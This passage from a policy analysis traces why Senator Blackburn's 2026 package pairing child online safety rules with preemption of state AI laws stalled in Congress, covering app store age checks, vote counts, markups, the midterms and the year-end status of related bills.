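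Minors would lose more privacy than adults. A 17-year-old who wanted an app for gay teenagers, or one about leaving an abusive home, would have to ask a parent first. The bill has no exception for a teenager who has good reason to fear a parent's reaction. Supporters can fairly reply that parents are entitled to supervise a child's downloads, and that most would use the power well.

The danger of stolen data is better documented. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside support company might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the company had used to review appeals about users' ages. The weak point was the backup method, in which people who fail an automated check or dispute its decision send in a document. If a store relied on facial estimation with an age threshold of 25, that group could include more than one in ten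 adults.

Texas has come closest to testing Lee's bill, but its checks began only in June 2026, and a few months is too short to show how often such data leaks. Discord's breach does not show that Apple or Google would handle documents as badly. Checking ages at the app store would also create fewer copies of each document than having every app run its own check, but a successful attack on one of the two giant stores could expose far more people than the Discord breach did.

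The bill offers some protection by letting stores collect and keep only what is strictly necessary to verify ages, obtain consent or "maintain compliance records", and by requiring safeguards such as encryption. *App Store Accountability Act*, a summary from Senator Mike Lee's office, says the bill prohibits keeping or sharing age category data "for any reason". The text does not support this, because it allows stores to keep records and requires them to share each user's category with developers. Congress could have answered much of the objection by requiring stores to delete documents after checking them and to accept age-only proof from anyone who had it.

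### The Cygnal poll

The polling firm Cygnal conducted the poll in which 83% of Americans supported app store age checks. The poll also found 81% support for age checks on pornography, according to Mitchell. The American Principles Project, which sponsored the poll, lists Lee's bill among those it supports.

Sponsorship does not make a poll wrong, and large majorities for protecting children online are believable. But people's answers could depend heavily on how the pollster described the checks, and Mitchell's article gives only the results, not the questions. The group's own summary of the bill, the American Principles Project's *App Store Accountability Act*, says it would make users under 18 verify their age and get a parent's consent to see adult content. Lee's bill would also verify adults' ages and require a parent's consent for every app. Someone could support the bill described in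 the summary but object to Lee's.

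## Whether the package could pass, and what happened to it

The package needed 60 votes in the Senate, however popular its age checks were in polls, and it never came to a vote. In the summer of 2026, Senate committees approved KOSA and the NO FAKES Act separately, and neither bill included a general override of state AI laws.

### Finding 60 votes

If all 53 Republican senators had supported the package, it would have needed seven Democrats. But some of the Republican votes were doubtful. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the most ardent Republican opponents of the 2025 moratorium. If Blackburn had voted for her own package and the other three against it, it would have needed ten Democrats. Paul was the least likely to change his mind, since he had also voted against KOSA in 2024.

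The package was built around KOSA, which had 75 cosponsors by August, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. At least 22 of them must have come from the Democratic side, more than the ten Democrats the package needed. But those senators had endorsed KOSA without preemption of state AI laws, and one of its two lead sponsors, Richard Blumenthal, wanted no preemption in the deal at all.

The negotiators could have tried to win Democrats over by rewriting the preemption clause, but almost any change would have lost them support elsewhere. The table below is inferred from positions people had taken by the end of June, since none of these versions came to a vote.

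| Change to the package | Support it would probably gain | Support it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Let states go further than the federal rules | Democrats; state attorneys general | White House officials who wanted broad preemption; technology companies |
| Bar states from the subjects the package covers | Companies that wanted uniform rules | Blumenthal and other Democrats |
| Displace state chatbot laws with no federal replacement | Companies with companion chatbots | Conservative child safety groups |
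| Add the GUARD Act as that replacement | The same child safety groups; Hawley | Companies with companion chatbots |
| Override state AI laws in general | White House officials who wanted broad preemption; AI developers | Most Democrats; Republicans who had fought the moratorium |
| Block lawsuits under state law | Meta | Blackburn; Democrats; bereaved parents |

A federal floor was the version most likely to attract Democrats, but it would have left in place most of the laws the White House wanted to displace. The administration would therefore have gained very little by supporting a duty of care that many Republicans disliked. A general override would have given the administration much more, but it would also have revived the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Axios recalled in June that the last time the administration tried preemption, advocacy groups and state lawmakers across the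 country inundated Republicans with complaints.

Blackburn's compromise, subject-matter preemption, might have satisfied neither side. It could have stopped states from strengthening KOSA's protections, which would have cost Democratic votes, while leaving most state AI laws alone, which disappointed the free-market groups. In early June, Semafor reporters already found it hard to imagine any preemption deal coming together that year, noting that Congress struggled to pass even uncontroversial bills.

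### The House vote of 29 June

The House passed its own child safety package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes, so it would have failed if 12 of its supporters had voted no instead.

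Preemption could easily have cost the bill 12 votes. On 5 March, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The Democrats objected partly to its preemption language. The bill won broad Democratic support only after Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone rewrote it as a federal floor. They changed other parts too, so comparing the two votes does not show how much preemption mattered. Even in June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted no, citing the state attorneys general who feared the bill would limit their powers.

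The vote did not rule out Blackburn's package. PYMNTS, citing Politico, expected senators to revisit whether a final bill should override some state AI laws. But the House would then have had to vote again, on a bill that included preemption of state AI laws and the duty of care, both of which its negotiators had left out.

### The Oval Office meeting of 20 July

Three weeks later, Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office to discuss the package. He did not give it a final endorsement, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and Punchbowl News. Duball counted only 33 working days left that year when both chambers planned to meet.

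Politico's anonymous sources said Cruz doubted the package's chances in the Senate, and Raw Story, relaying a later Politico report, wrote that he told Trump it had no realistic path there. Punchbowl reported after the meeting that Cruz would ultimately back Blackburn's framework. These reports could all be accurate, since a senator can expect a bill to fail and still intend to vote for it. Cruz's doubts mattered more than his vote because he chaired the committee that would have to take up much of the package.

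Blackburn described the meeting optimistically in a statement quoted by Duball. She said Trump had invited the senators "to continue our discussions on the best path forward for my legislative package", and that she hoped to get "this agreement across the finish line before the end of the year". The first phrase was more accurate than the second, because six weeks after the talks became public, the participants were still discussing how to proceed and the president had not publicly agreed to anything.

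### The cancelled markup and the one that replaced it

Cruz had been considering a committee markup of AI bills on 29 July. He told Politico in June that the markup would be for "legislation that has a real chance of passing into law", and that he would choose the bills after seeing where the two parties agreed. Duball thought Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before he could confidently bring Blackburn's package before the committee.

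That markup never took place. Stan writes that Cruz cancelled a session scheduled before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. The session was presumably the AI markup planned for late July, although Duball had found nothing officially scheduled when he wrote.

Cruz then held a child safety markup. In May, he had promised parents at a rally outside the Capitol that his committee would advance KOSA, according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee did so by voice vote on 5 August, using a revised text from Blackburn. She told the committee that "we are going to get it signed into law", according to Tech Policy Press.

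Another event at that session suggests how the full package might have fared. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed that KOSA require social media companies to report how much advertising they provide for mental health resources. He withdrew the proposal after the committee's leaders said they wanted a clean bill, though he hoped to see it in a broader package later. Leaders who were unwilling to add a reporting requirement would have been unlikely to add an override of state law.

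The committee also voted 15 to 13, along party lines, for the SCREEN Act, the bill on pornography sites. Too few senators were present in person for the vote to count, so the committee would have to vote again. The Democrats' unanimous opposition was a bad sign for the package's age verification requirements, though their objections may have been specific to the SCREEN Act. Lee's app store bill, which was not on the agenda, would affect far more adults.

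The markup weakened the White House's bargaining position because it moved KOSA closer to a floor vote without preemption attached. Senate Democrats no longer needed a deal with Trump to get the bill through committee.

### The September talks on catastrophic risk

In September, a different group of senators was discussing preemption. Stan, citing Reuters, reported that Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

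Reuters based its account on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

The reported terms included none of the three measures Blackburn's office had listed in June. These talks also included a Democrat, while no Democrat was publicly involved in Blackburn's negotiations with the White House.

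On 29 September, Cruz said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar, and that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he said this while blocking an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner wanted a new federal board to set binding safety standards, and Cruz thought the bill would give it too much authority.

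The same day, Trump and technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not commit to writing legislation. The House had planned to be away from mid-September until early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Even if the Senate had passed a package that month, the House would probably not have voted on it before the election.

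By then Blackburn was trying to pass one of her measures, the NO FAKES Act, on its own. She asked for unanimous consent on 30 September, and Cruz objected.

### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities in the next Congress at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

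A preemption bill backed by every Republican needed seven Democratic votes to reach 60 in the outgoing Senate and would need 16 in the new one. A Democratic bill would need only four Republican votes, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will therefore probably need his signature to pass new federal rules on AI or child safety, and he could ask for preemption in return. That would resemble the June trade, except that Democrats would decide which bills came to the floor.

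They would also have more reason to protect state law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A federal ceiling would restrict many more Democratic officials, including some who had just promised voters action on data centers and digital surveillance.

Blackburn won her race for governor on the same day. Duball had pointed out in July that as governor she might support the kinds of state laws her package was meant to restrict.

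### Year-end legislation

The outgoing Congress still had several weeks after the election to attach other proposals to must-pass bills, as House Republicans had hoped to do with preemption in 2025. In July, the House had passed its version of the annual defense bill and a temporary funding measure lasting until 4 December, according to i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026).

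Senators did use the defense bill to advance child safety legislation. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that a set of amendments to the Senate version included a bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin. The Hawley-Durbin bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse, and would penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. Durbin, who was about to retire, urged Congress to pass the defense bill partly because it included this measure.

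Hawley and Durbin's bill would expand platforms' liability, whereas Meta had wanted Congress to limit it. Mollenkamp's article mentions no attempt to add KOSA, the NO FAKES Act or preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. There could have been a private effort, but supporters of such well-known bills would have had little reason to keep it quiet.

### The position in early December 2026

Blackburn does not appear to have introduced the package or published its text. Mitchell expected a bill soon after 17 June, but later reports give no bill number, and Duball still called the package a "proposal" in July. Blackburn's March draft was a different and much longer text.

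| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackburn's package | No public text or bill number; no reported endorsement from Trump |
| Senate KOSA | Approved in committee on 5 August; no floor vote reported |
| House KIDS Act | Passed by the House on 29 June; no Senate vote reported |
| NO FAKES Act | Approved in committee on 18 June; Cruz blocked quick passage on 30 September |
| App Store Accountability Act | Introduced in May 2025; not among the bills in the August markup |
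| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Still under negotiation in late September; no public text reported |

Congress had therefore enacted neither half of the trade. State AI laws remained in force except where a court had blocked them, and the December 2025 executive order remained the administration's main tool against them. The administration's year-end deadline for a national AI law, which Proskauer (2026) had called ambitious in March, was less than four weeks away. If Congress did not pass a bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

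### Why the package stalled

The shortage of Democratic votes is the main explanation for what happened to the package. Democrats had doubted the administration's intentions since spring. In April, Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) quoted a senior Democratic aide as saying, "I don't take any of this very seriously", and Nu Wexler, a former technology company employee, as saying that the tech right was accustomed to "brute force" and lacked the skills to pass a bipartisan bill. With Trump in office, some Democrats were uneasy even about KOSA by itself. On the day of the August markup, Ed Markey said his fears that officials would use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people were "especially heightened" because of how Trump's Federal Trade Commission was treating transgender children (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

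Democrats also had good reason to wait. By July they were preparing for the possibility of controlling one or both chambers of Congress, which would let them write a child safety bill on their own terms. Nobody can know how many would have accepted a narrow preemption clause, because no one outside the negotiations could read one.

The White House had no position on the package, as an official confirmed to Politico in June, and this helps explain why no bill had been published. Trump's support might have led to a published bill and a committee vote, and it would have reassured hesitant Republicans. But it could not have won over seven Democrats, and some Democrats might have trusted the package less because he supported it.

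Disagreement between the House and Senate was a serious obstacle for KOSA, but the package never got far enough for it to be decisive. The House had let KOSA die in 2024, when it included no AI preemption. After the August markup, senators from both parties dismissed the House version as inadequate, while House members defended it as a significant step, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The disagreement may have had an earlier, indirect effect. Duball thought the House's work on child safety and AI was part of the reason Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant in July. A president would understandably hesitate to endorse a Senate package three weeks after the House had passed a rival one.

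Cruz and Blackburn's rivalry is a weak explanation. IAPP reported in 2025 that leaders of both chambers' commerce committees were frustrated by Blackburn's withdrawal from the moratorium deal, and Axios (2025) found frustration in both parties. But Cruz could have punished her by holding back KOSA, the bill she cared about most. Instead, he put it on the agenda, adopted her revised text and promised to seek a floor vote. His warning to Trump may have been partly personal, but it was also a reasonable assessment of the Senate.

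Attention began shifting to frontier AI while the talks were under way. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes new federal export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to one of its models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether to slow frontier development dominated technology policy by September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The package was already in trouble by then, since Trump had not endorsed it and the Commerce Committee had advanced KOSA without it. The new concern about frontier AI helps explain why nobody revived the package in the autumn. Senators who wanted to override state AI laws could now do so through Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks, without first settling the disputes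 over KOSA, digital replicas and age checks.
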